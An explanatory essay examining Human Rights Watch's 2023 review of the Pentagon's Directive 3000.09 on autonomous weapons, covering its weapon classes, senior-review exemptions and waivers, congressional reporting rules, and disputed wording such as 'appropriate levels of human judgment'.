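# Human Rights Watch's 2023 review of the US directive on autonomous weapons

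## The US directive and the review of it

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The department first issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a new edition on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published a review of the new edition (the "HRW review") on 14 February 2023. They called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems that such weapons raise.

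### What a Pentagon directive is

A directive is an instruction from the leaders of the Department of Defense to the rest of the department. The department's *DoDD Standards*, an archived drafting guide, reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, and limits their content to setting policy, assigning responsibility and delegating authority. According to the *DoD Issuances Website*, the department's standing orders carry out federal law, executive orders and presidential directives, and so rank below them. Ashton Carter signed the first edition of Directive 3000.09 as Deputy Secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved the second in the same post. Because the directive is not a statute, a successor could approve a third without asking Congress.

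The directive is still binding within the Department of Defense. It covers the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and the defense agencies, and it applies to a weapon from design through testing to use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* argued before the second edition came out that the directive is more than a statement of principles because it assigns authority and duties. It has no force outside the department, so it does not bind police forces, border agencies or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has had an active part in the use of armed drones. It also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

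Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explained in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that it gave the department a procedure for thinking through and reviewing such weapons. He added that it left open the larger question of what the department's policy on autonomy and human control was. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) states a narrow purpose, which is to set guidelines that make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" (roughly, force used against people or objects that nobody meant to target) less likely and less harmful. Its glossary lists many ways a weapon might fail, including coding errors, jamming and enemy decoys.

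The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, noted that the department released its text "quietly" while news of that report was spreading. The report could at most have affected the day of release, since two days is hardly enough for a working group to draft fifteen pages and get them signed. The directive made the United States the first country with an official policy on autonomous weapons.

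### Three classes of weapon

The department classes a weapon by what is left for the operator to do once the weapon is switched on.

An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage (use force against) targets without further intervention by an operator. For example, a crew launches Israel's Harpy drone toward an area, where it circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but no one chooses the particular radar.

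An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Phalanx gun on US warships, which finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself because a sailor would be too slow. The crew can shut it off.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One example is a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile, which steers itself to the tank the gunner picked. The weapon may also find and identify possible targets, prioritize selected ones and time the shot, as long as a person decides which targets to engage. The class includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the department relies on tactics and training to make it likely that the missile's seeker, when it switches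 on, will have only the operator's chosen targets in view. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can therefore depend on how troops use it as well as on its design.

The 2012 directive left the phrase "specific target group" undefined. If an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model, then a weapon that roamed in search of such tanks would count as only semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch itself read the class that broadly in 2013, describing semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage targets "or types of targets" chosen by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) rules out this reading. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary on the new edition, considered this the edition's most significant clarification.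 This seems right, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, in which three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The debate over definitions has continued, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them instead.

### The 2023 edition

Officials presented the reissue as a minor update. The department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), quoted an unnamed official who called it "a clarification, not a major change" and gave three reasons for it: technology had advanced, the department had reorganized, and the security environment had changed. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the text, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s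 update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He said one aim was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of what the directive meant.

The 2012 directive needed clarifying. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quoted the remark and called it "simply wrong". Officers who wanted to follow the rules also had a more practical problem, Scharre pointed out, because the directive described a senior review without making clear how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it.

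The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and most of the new material is administrative. The new edition adds a working group to support the three officials, an address for requests, a flow chart, and definitions of "fielding" and "formal development". It also gives duties to offices that did not exist in 2012 and restates the ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the department adopted in 2020. Some changes went beyond "clarification". The department widened the exemptions, for instance to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and altered several phrases that critics cared about. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive again within 90 days.

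### The authors and their first assessment

The two organizations had already called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* before the 2023 edition of the directive. In 2012, Human Rights Watch also co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In April 2013, the two organizations published *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, which contains many of the complaints they repeated in 2023.

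Human Rights Watch was warmer in 2013. It called the 2012 directive a positive step and "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, because the only unsupervised weapons that could go through ordinary approval were those for non-lethal uses. It also did not object to lighter rules for defensive systems like the Phalanx, which it considered automatic rather than autonomous. But "moratorium" was generous, since a weapon outside the listed uses could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it. It is more natural to see this approval as a licensing procedure than as the waiver of a ban that Human Rights Watch took it to be. Gubrud, reading the same text in the week of its release, saw a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons. Horowitz's account ten years later gives the department's view that the directive "does not prohibit the development of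 any particular weapon system".

The criticisms in the 2013 document were these:

- The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive most of the review requirements in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase with no definition.
- The testing rules might be impossible to satisfy. Adversaries adapt, and no test could prove in advance that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances.
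- Fights between robots are unpredictable and could harm civilians even when the intended targets are machines.
- Nobody knew what "appropriate levels of human judgment" meant. Could one operator in charge of a dozen supervised weapons meet the standard?
- The department could approve sales abroad, after which the United States would lose exclusive control of the weapons.
- The policy was temporary, with an expiry date of 21 November 2022, and voluntary, so it might not survive if other countries deployed such weapons first.
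- It did not bind the CIA.

The 2023 review repeated the earlier complaints about the waiver, the undefined standard of judgment, foreign sales and the CIA, but not the doubts about testing and about robots fighting robots. It mentioned expiry only to say that the new edition would last up to ten years, a limit it took from the department's general rules on directives. The expiry date was never much of a safeguard or a threat. The department's May 2017 copy of the 2012 directive no longer contains the expiry clause, and that edition stayed in force until the new one replaced it, two months after the original expiry date.

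In 2023, HRW newly criticized the changes in the directive's wording and the secrecy about whether any weapon had ever gone through senior review. Its older complaints, if they are right, show that the department had ten years to fix certain passages and did not. Only the complaints about new wording and new rules could show that the 2023 directive is worse than the one before it.

### How the authors worked and what they concluded

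The HRW review is a short document with 37 footnotes that argues mostly by comparing the old and new editions of the directive. This comparison is its most solid part, because anyone can repeat it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, correctly counted six uses of the phrase "sufficient confidence" in the new edition and none in the old. But comparing the texts cannot show why the drafters changed a phrase, or whether engineers and commanders will do anything differently because of it.

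Human Rights Watch took the drafters' reasons from a Pentagon briefing for civil society groups, held by conference call on 30 January 2023, which its review cites five times. The call took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not identify the speaker, so the review does not name the official and readers have only Human Rights Watch's own notes to go on. The review uses those notes to give the department's explanation for nearly every change of wording it criticizes, which is fairer than an advocacy group has to be. But the notes are evidence only of what one official was willing to tell critics. They do not bind the department, and a later official could read the same phrase another way.

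Klare contributed an email of 9 February, which the HRW review cites three times. The email is the source for the count and for two interpretations: that it is unclear who decides when a weapon needs senior review, and that more specific procedures may speed up the development of autonomous weapons. The second is an outside expert's forecast, which may well be right, but the review contains no data on development times to support it.

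The HRW review is best read as an analysis of a policy, because it had the least evidence on practice and contains very little about how the Pentagon behaves. It cites a 2019 press report in which a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. It also cites a paper from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background studies for members of Congress, saying that no weapon was known to have undergone one. Both sources concern the 2012 directive, and the second leaves open the possibility that a review took place without being known. When someone at the briefing asked whether any weapon had gone through the procedure, the official declined to discuss individual systems. The HRW review appeared twenty days after the new edition took effect, too early for anyone to have seen it applied.

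Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the 2023 directive contains some improvements. Designers must now limit a weapon's engagements to a geographic area as well as a period of time, and a substantially modified weapon needs a new senior review. But Human Rights Watch argues that the main loopholes of the 2012 directive remain and that some of the new wording is weaker than the old. The International Human Rights Clinic warns more bluntly in its own summary that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling their development.

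Finally, Human Rights Watch argues that US policy has fallen out of step with "a majority of states", which want a binding treaty. It puts their number at more than 70. That is well under half of the 193 members of the United Nations, so the phrase must refer to a majority of the states that have taken part in the debate.

In 2013 the same authors had wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2023 they wanted bans on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest. They asked the United States to:

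1. make senior reviews under the 2023 directive transparent, and limit the use of waivers;
2. adopt national law and policy that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others;
3. work for a new international treaty that does the same.

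## Which weapons need senior approval, and how it can be waived

Senior review is an approval on top of the checks that every US weapon must pass. The directive does not cover some weapons, including cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones, unguided bombs, and missiles that an operator steers by hand, so these do not need senior review. It covers others but exempts them from senior review. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing, training and legal review.

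### The four exemptions

The Department of Defense exempts these weapons in the 2023 directive:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode intended for autonomous use.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets, and not people.
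3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again by attacking only materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The new exemption for defending uncrewed craft is worded more loosely than the one for defending crews and bases. It does not mention "local defense" or time-critical attacks. Read literally, it could cover a supervised weapon that guards an uncrewed boat by destroying a missile launcher on shore before it fires.

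The Human Rights Watch review calls the weapons exempted for base and ship defense "semi-autonomous", but the directive's term is "operator-supervised autonomous". This error makes the exemption sound narrower than it is, because a supervised weapon picks its own targets and fires unless someone stops it. Human Rights Watch still accepted that an exception of this kind "may be legitimate".

The 2023 directive also omits a safeguard from the Department of Defense's 2012 version, which required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. The omission may make little practical difference, since a drone designed to choose targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and so would not be exempt.

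### The two approvals

A weapon that is not exempt needs the approval of three officials before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can stop it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

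Formal development starts fairly late, at "Milestone B" for a major program, when the department commits to full engineering work, and after a preliminary design review for other programs. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written after he had left the Pentagon, Horowitz (2025) stressed that the directive does not limit research, experiments or prototypes before that point. But the definition of fielding includes putting prototypes into operational use, so the military cannot use a prototype in war and treat it as an experiment.

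The officials check plans and designs at the first approval and mostly results at the second:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | The design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Controls, tactics and training have demonstrably allowed this |
| Time and place | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate check |
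| People and objects not targeted | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are understandable |
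| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | Use will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

In 2023 the department added the check on risks to people and objects that are not targeted, but Human Rights Watch did not credit the department for this change.

Observers disagree about how demanding the senior review is. CSIS called the 2012 version "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz calls the current one "a simple checklist" of rules that already apply to every weapon. Horowitz's description fits the requirements, since any competent program would have to test its weapon and consult lawyers anyway. However, it is unusual that three of the department's most senior officials must sign off on the answers.

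An approved weapon must go through both stages of review again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. An existing weapon converted to autonomous operation also needs review, unless its new use is exempt. Human Rights Watch suggested that these rules might answer an old complaint that armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed for surveillance. But the rules would have made little difference in that case, because a drone whose pilot chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon, and arming it would not trigger senior review today.

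### Four invented weapons

A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, is exempt from senior review. It qualifies because missiles are materiel, the ship has a crew and the attack is time-critical. Horowitz confirms that the Phalanx, a real gun of this kind, needs no senior review because it is purely defensive.

Suppose a soldier launches a munition that steers itself to a particular tank. Because the soldier chose the target, the munition is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt.

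The soldier could instead send the same munition to search a valley and destroy any tank of that model. No one has selected a particular tank, and a tank model is not a "specific target group" under the 2023 definition, so the munition is operating as an autonomous weapon. None of the exemptions covers this use. If the developer intends both uses, the munition needs senior review even though one of them is semi-autonomous. If the army has already fielded it only for use against individually selected tanks, a commander must get approval before using it to search for targets.

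Finally, suppose a drone searches the valley for enemy soldiers and attacks them. It also needs senior review, and the officials would use the same list as for the tank hunter, because the directive has no stricter test for weapons that target people. Passing the test might still be harder. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine proving that a weapon can recognize enemy ships or planes than proving that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

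Real cases can fall between these four. Tan imagines a swarm of drones launched at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected the formation, but if the drones search for the tanks one by one, they have to decide which tanks belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether that is still semi-autonomous.

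The classification also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, not only on what the weapon can do. Tan gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defense company. They can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change in procedure may be enough to make such a drone autonomous. The directive makes the heads of the combatant commands responsible for preventing that change without approval, but people outside the department couldn't easily tell whether they had prevented it.

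### The waiver

If war broke out, the army might want the tank hunter and the people hunter immediately. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review. If the Deputy Secretary agrees, the army can develop and field both weapons without the two approvals or the checks in the table. The directive still does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, and it makes a waiver no harder to get for the people hunter than for the tank hunter.

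The waiver clause covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires the approvals. The army would still have to design both weapons to allow appropriate human judgment, test them, train their operators and follow the law of war when using the weapons.

Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". It says "specific high-level department officials" can waive the requirements, which is slightly wrong, because those officials can only request a waiver and only the Deputy Secretary can grant one. However, requesting a waiver has probably become easier. The 2012 clause listed the requesting officials with "and", which suggests they had to ask together, while the 2023 clause uses "or".

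The waiver power may not be a loophole, because the Deputy Secretary could rewrite the whole directive anyway. A stronger objection is that the directive does not require anyone to disclose a waiver, whereas a rewritten directive is normally public. Until Congress intervened, the department could have waived senior review for the people hunter without telling anyone outside.

Human Rights Watch also overlooked a change that would have strengthened its case. The 2012 clause allowed the Deputy Secretary to waive everything in senior review "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 clause has no such exception, so a waiver can now remove the legal checks in the last row of the table.

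Even with a waiver, paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 directive requires the military services to review the legality of any autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. But the rules for senior review would no longer require them to finish that legal review before the weapon moves to its next stage, or to coordinate it with the Pentagon's General Counsel. Other department rules may still require both. Even so, the change weakens the text, and the drafters could have avoided it by keeping one clause.

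### Who decides whether a weapon needs review

The directive does specify who decides whether a weapon needs approval, which Human Rights Watch and Klare found unclear, but the answer is spread across three places. The military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must submit any weapon that needs approval. The acquisition chief must ensure that the department's purchasing rules require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials from across the department advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

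In practice, the organization that wants the weapon first decides whether it needs senior approval. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, Horowitz described the working group as a "clearing house" for developers with questions. He also told Breaking Defense that the group prepares the paperwork while senior officials decide on each weapon. Neither role lets the group call in a weapon that a service has wrongly treated as exempt. The under secretaries could presumably intervene if they heard of one, but the directive does not require anyone to check. Human Rights Watch was therefore wrong if it meant that the directive assigns the first decision to nobody, but it was right that the arrangement deserves more scrutiny.

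### What is known about its use

Almost nothing is public about how the department has used senior review. The fullest statement is still from 2019, when the Pentagon said it had not required any weapon to undergo the review. Breaking Defense concluded that either no proposed weapon had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or any such weapon had received a waiver. A third possibility is that a military service had wrongly classed a weapon as exempt.

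Officials became less forthcoming after the reissue. DefenseScoop asked for months whether any weapon had entered senior review, but by October 2023 it had received no clear answer, like the civil society groups at the January briefing. A spokesperson repeated that the department could not comment on particular weapons and did not explain why. Only a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said more, telling DefenseScoop at a conference in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" but that the details were "not unclassified". This remark is the best public evidence that any weapon has entered senior review, but it is weak because the expert did not identify a weapon or an outcome.

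In December 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) still described officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Tan knew of no report that the military had authorized an offensive one, and of no official denial. The directive does not support Tan's further conclusion that the military does not currently authorize such weapons, because it allows officials to approve them and those officials have not disclosed whether they have done so.

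### What Congress now requires

Congress has ordered the department to tell lawmakers much of what officials would not tell reporters. Section 1066 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires a yearly report to the congressional defense committees. The first was due on 31 December 2025, and the duty ends on 31 December 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that:

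- senior officials have approved, with dates;
- have received a waiver, with dates;
- are still under review;
- failed to win approval.

A year later, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to notify the same committees within 30 days of any waiver, under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act (set out in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. This requirement has no end date. The section also requires the yearly reports to cover waivers of "any legal review", which addresses the gap that the 2023 waiver clause opened.

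These laws partly address the HRW review's first recommendation, which was to make senior reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. They keep Congress informed, but not necessarily the public. The reports and notices must be unclassified, but the Secretary may put details in a classified annex, and neither section requires publication. The department does not appear to have published the first report.

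The laws do not limit waivers. The Deputy Secretary can grant as many as before, and the committees may learn of one only after the military has fielded the weapon. Having to explain each waiver to Congress could still discourage the Deputy Secretary from granting them casually.

The larger gap is that a weapon a service has judged exempt appears on none of the four lists, because it needs neither senior review nor a waiver. If the army called its tank hunter semi-autonomous, Congress could receive complete and accurate reports every year without learning that the weapon existed. A list of exemption decisions would close this gap, and the department should already have the records, because the directive requires the acquisition chief to have them kept.

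Both reporting duties carry over to any later edition of the directive, including the rewrite that President Trump ordered. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the rewrite was due by early September 2026, but the department does not appear to have published it by early December. Only the directive still requires senior review, although *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the requirement into law.

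### Exports and the pace of development

Human Rights Watch also says the directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation" of autonomous weapons, because it allows sales abroad. The directive adds no new limit on these sales. It sends each one through the Defense Department's existing procedures for protecting technology, in almost the same words as in 2012, and the policy chief approves the department's position. Those procedures can still block a sale. And most of the countries that Human Rights Watch names as investing in such weapons, including China, Russia, Israel and Turkey, have their own arms industries, which no Pentagon export rule could restrain.

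Critics also charge that more specific procedures may speed up the development of autonomous weapons. The directive's defenders largely agree with them on the facts. Klare told Breaking Defense that the new edition was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what they had to do. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the same clarity as good governance. Horowitz openly wants the department to adopt autonomy faster, and has written that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons. Correcting that belief would remove an obstacle to developing them.

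It is harder to know whether development sped up. In May 2025, more than two years after the directive was reissued, Horowitz was still complaining that the same misunderstandings were holding the department back. If he is right, the clearer procedure had less effect than Human Rights Watch had feared and he had hoped.

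## What the changed wording does

Besides the loopholes in senior review, Human Rights Watch objected to how the department reworded the directive. The table compares the two editions and gives the reasons Human Rights Watch recorded at the Pentagon's briefing on 30 January 2023.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Pentagon's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" people or objects not meant as targets | Force "against" such people or objects | To broaden the term |
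| Control | Minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements or "loss of control" to unauthorized parties | Minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" | Technical accuracy |
| Testing | Will "ensure" that weapons work as expected | Will "provide sufficient confidence" that they do | None recorded |
| Duties | Often "shall" | "Will" | Style guide |
| Operator | "Human operator" | "Operator" | None recorded |
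| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same | Not applicable |

Scharre's line-by-line commentary offers a second opinion on these changes, though he is not neutral, having helped write the directive's first edition. He set out to discuss only the most significant changes, and included the one about testing but not those involving "unintended engagement" and "loss of control".

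### "Unintended engagement"

Because the directive's guidelines focus on unintended engagements, a narrower definition of that term would narrow the whole policy. Human Rights Watch thought the new definition did this, so that the policy now covered attacks on the wrong target but not other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later hurts civilians.

Human Rights Watch ended its quotation of the new definition with a full stop where the directive has a comma. The directive's sentence continues "including unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which means damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition ends with the same clause. Human Rights Watch marked its cut in the old definition with an ellipsis but did not mark the cut in the new one, so its readers could not tell that the new definition kept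 the clause.

The missing clause resolves most of the objection. Suppose a drone attacks a tank parked beside an electricity substation, and the blast wrecks the substation. If the damage exceeds what the law or the commander allows, it counts as an unintended engagement under both editions. If the drone instead mistakes the substation for a tank and attacks it, that also counts under both, because nobody meant to target the substation.

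Part of the objection still holds, because the 2023 wording may not cover indirect harm. Suppose a strike cuts off a hospital's power and patients die. Under the 2012 wording, their deaths could count as damage "resulting" from the strike. Under the 2023 wording, nobody used force "against" them, so their deaths count only if "collateral damage" includes indirect harm, and the directive does not define that term. Read literally, the 2012 wording also covered lawful, expected damage to bystanders, but the drafters probably did not intend this, since they would then have had no reason to add that *unacceptable* levels of damage counted.

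The Pentagon official's claim that the change broadened the term is also partly right. If a missile fired by mistake at a civilian car misses and causes no damage, it is still force "against" the car, so it counts under the 2023 wording, though not clearly under the old one. The new definition also mentions commanders, so an attack that the operator intended but the commander did not can now count. Overall, the definition now covers more attacks on the wrong target but slightly fewer side effects.

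### "Loss of control"

Human Rights Watch complained that the department had deleted several references to "control", a word that US diplomats had repeatedly opposed in international talks. It cited as an example the rule that weapons must be robust enough to minimize failures. The 2012 version mentioned failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 version does not say what the failures might lead to. The official replied that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that it was "cleaner" to remove it and focus on judgment.

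The department was still concerned about hijacked weapons. The 2023 directive mentions "unauthorized parties" eight times, always in connection with interference. Interference is broader than the old phrase, because an enemy can jam or deceive a weapon without taking control of it.

Human Rights Watch could have chosen a better example, such as the removal of the phrase "loss of control". The phrase appears 11 times in the 2012 directive, and eight of those passages do not mention unauthorized parties. Those eight could therefore cover a weapon that nobody controls, such as a drone that fails to return when ordered because of a software fault. The phrase does not appear in the 2023 directive. Some of the corresponding passages refer to interference by outsiders, and others refer only to failures.

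The change may matter little in practice. The 2012 drafters may have used the short phrase as shorthand for the long one, and the runaway drone would still be a "failure" under the 2023 definition because it does not perform as intended. But the older text named the danger that worries critics most, while readers of the newer one must infer it from a general definition.

The word "control" still appears in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which requires that "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets. The department therefore still uses the word "control" when a person picks the targets, but uses "judgment" for weapons that pick their own.

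### Judgment or control

Scharre called the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" a centerpiece of the US position at the United Nations and thought changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch and many governments prefer "meaningful human control".

The judgment standard is a design rule requiring that a weapon allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. They can exercise most of that judgment before launch. In the earlier example of the munition that hunts tanks in a valley, the commander judges whether civilians are likely to be there, how long the search should last, and whether the munition can reliably tell a tank from a truck. Nobody has to approve each attack after that. The Congressional Research Service's primer similarly describes the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to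 use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

Control requires more than judgment. Human Rights Watch argues that the word covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. If the commander had sensibly judged the valley to be empty, but a bus full of civilians drove into it after launch, someone would still need a way to act on the new information.

The directive partly addresses this. It requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must stop or seek operator input. However, only operator-supervised weapons must let a person intervene during an attack. The tank hunter could meet the judgment standard even if nobody were watching when the bus arrived.

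The US preference follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a strict demand for control over each attack would rule out the whole class, while the judgment standard leaves room for it. Defenders of the US wording can add that control sometimes means little in practice. A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun has only seconds to decide whether an approaching object is a missile. The more important decision came earlier, when the captain turned the gun on. Human Rights Watch could reply that control includes judgment, so a button that nobody has time to use properly would not give *meaningful* control. This seems fair, but supporters of control must then say how much time and information is enough.

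Human Rights Watch also complains that neither edition makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The directive does specify who decides. The military services must design weapons to allow appropriate judgment and certify that operators are trained to exercise it. For weapons that need senior review, three officials must check the result.

The 2023 directive still leaves open what counts as appropriate. It adds only that the officials must consider judgment in the planning and use that developers expect for the weapon. Scharre explained that how troops use a weapon can affect its safety and lawfulness. The addition is sensible, but it does not settle whether one operator can supervise a dozen weapons, a question Human Rights Watch raised in 2013. When a Senate committee proposed more detailed requirements in 2026, Liang noted that the phrase still lacked a clear definition.

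A flexible standard is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts soldiers need different kinds of human involvement. But the flexibility also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that a weapon breaches the standard. The word "meaningful" is no more precise on its own, and the HRW review does not define it.

US allies do not all treat the two standards as rivals. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the US wording. The goal of British doctrine is "meaningful human control", to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording combines the critics' term "control" with the Pentagon's term "appropriate", so a government can accept "control" and keep most of the flexibility that the United States wants.

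### "Sufficient confidence"

Human Rights Watch has a stronger case about testing. In 2012 the department wrote that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and are robust. In 2023 it wrote that they would provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre agreed that the new wording is "a softer requirement".

The count of six uses makes the change look bigger than it is. Only one of the six directly replaces "ensure". Another describes how the department's head of operational testing should evaluate weapons. The other four occur in nearly identical instructions to keep monitoring weapons and to test them again if their design or surroundings change. This monitoring duty was a safeguard added in 2023, and Scharre linked it to the brittleness of artificial intelligence, which can fail when conditions differ from those in its tests.

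Section 3, which contains the testing rules, also keeps "ensure" in its opening. The rules aim "to ensure" that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries and are robust enough to minimize failures. People could therefore cite different passages of the directive to support either the lower or the higher standard.

Human Rights Watch also argued that the new sentence implies that a weapon will be robust enough once the measures are complete. But the old sentence implied this more strongly, since it said the same measures would "ensure" it. Testing cannot ensure this, as Human Rights Watch itself had argued in 2013. "Sufficient confidence" describes more accurately what tests can provide, but the phrase doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

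Under a new passage in the definition of "failure", minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. As Scharre put it, "Zero failures is not expected." The 2012 directive did not explain "minimize", so a strict reader could have taken it to require more. Human Rights Watch quoted the words about never engaging targets, but the words about acceptable levels, which it left out, would have supported its argument better.

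The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expected these thresholds to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be.

The department made two smaller changes that Human Rights Watch did not mention. The main testing rule once required weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and it now limits this to adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This gives developers an excuse not to prepare for unlikely countermeasures. But the checks in senior review became stricter in one respect. A design once had to minimize the probability *or* the consequences of failures, and now it must minimize both. Read literally, the old text would have allowed a weapon that rarely failed but caused a disaster when it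 did.

### "Will" and "operator"

Human Rights Watch observed that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" suggests only that something is certain to happen. The Pentagon official said the new wording was not "an intentional change" and pointed to the department's style guide. Human Rights Watch checked the guide and quoted its instruction, "Do not use 'shall,'" in a footnote.

The explanation is convincing. The 2012 directive already used "will" for some of its most important duties, including the rule that weapons go through rigorous testing. The 2023 directive also uses "must" for important requirements, such as approval of certain weapons by three officials. Legal reviews now "must address" whether a weapon is consistent with the law, whereas in 2012 they "should ensure" that it was.

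The ban on "shall" does not explain every change of verb. The 2012 directive stated that people who authorized or operated these weapons "must" do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The 2023 directive changed "must" to "will." This seems to have no practical effect, because the law of war binds these people either way.

The change from "human operator" to "operator" has no effect either, because both the 2012 and 2023 directives define an operator as "a person". Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the 2023 directive does so, and Scharre dismissed the worry that the new wording would let machines control other machines.

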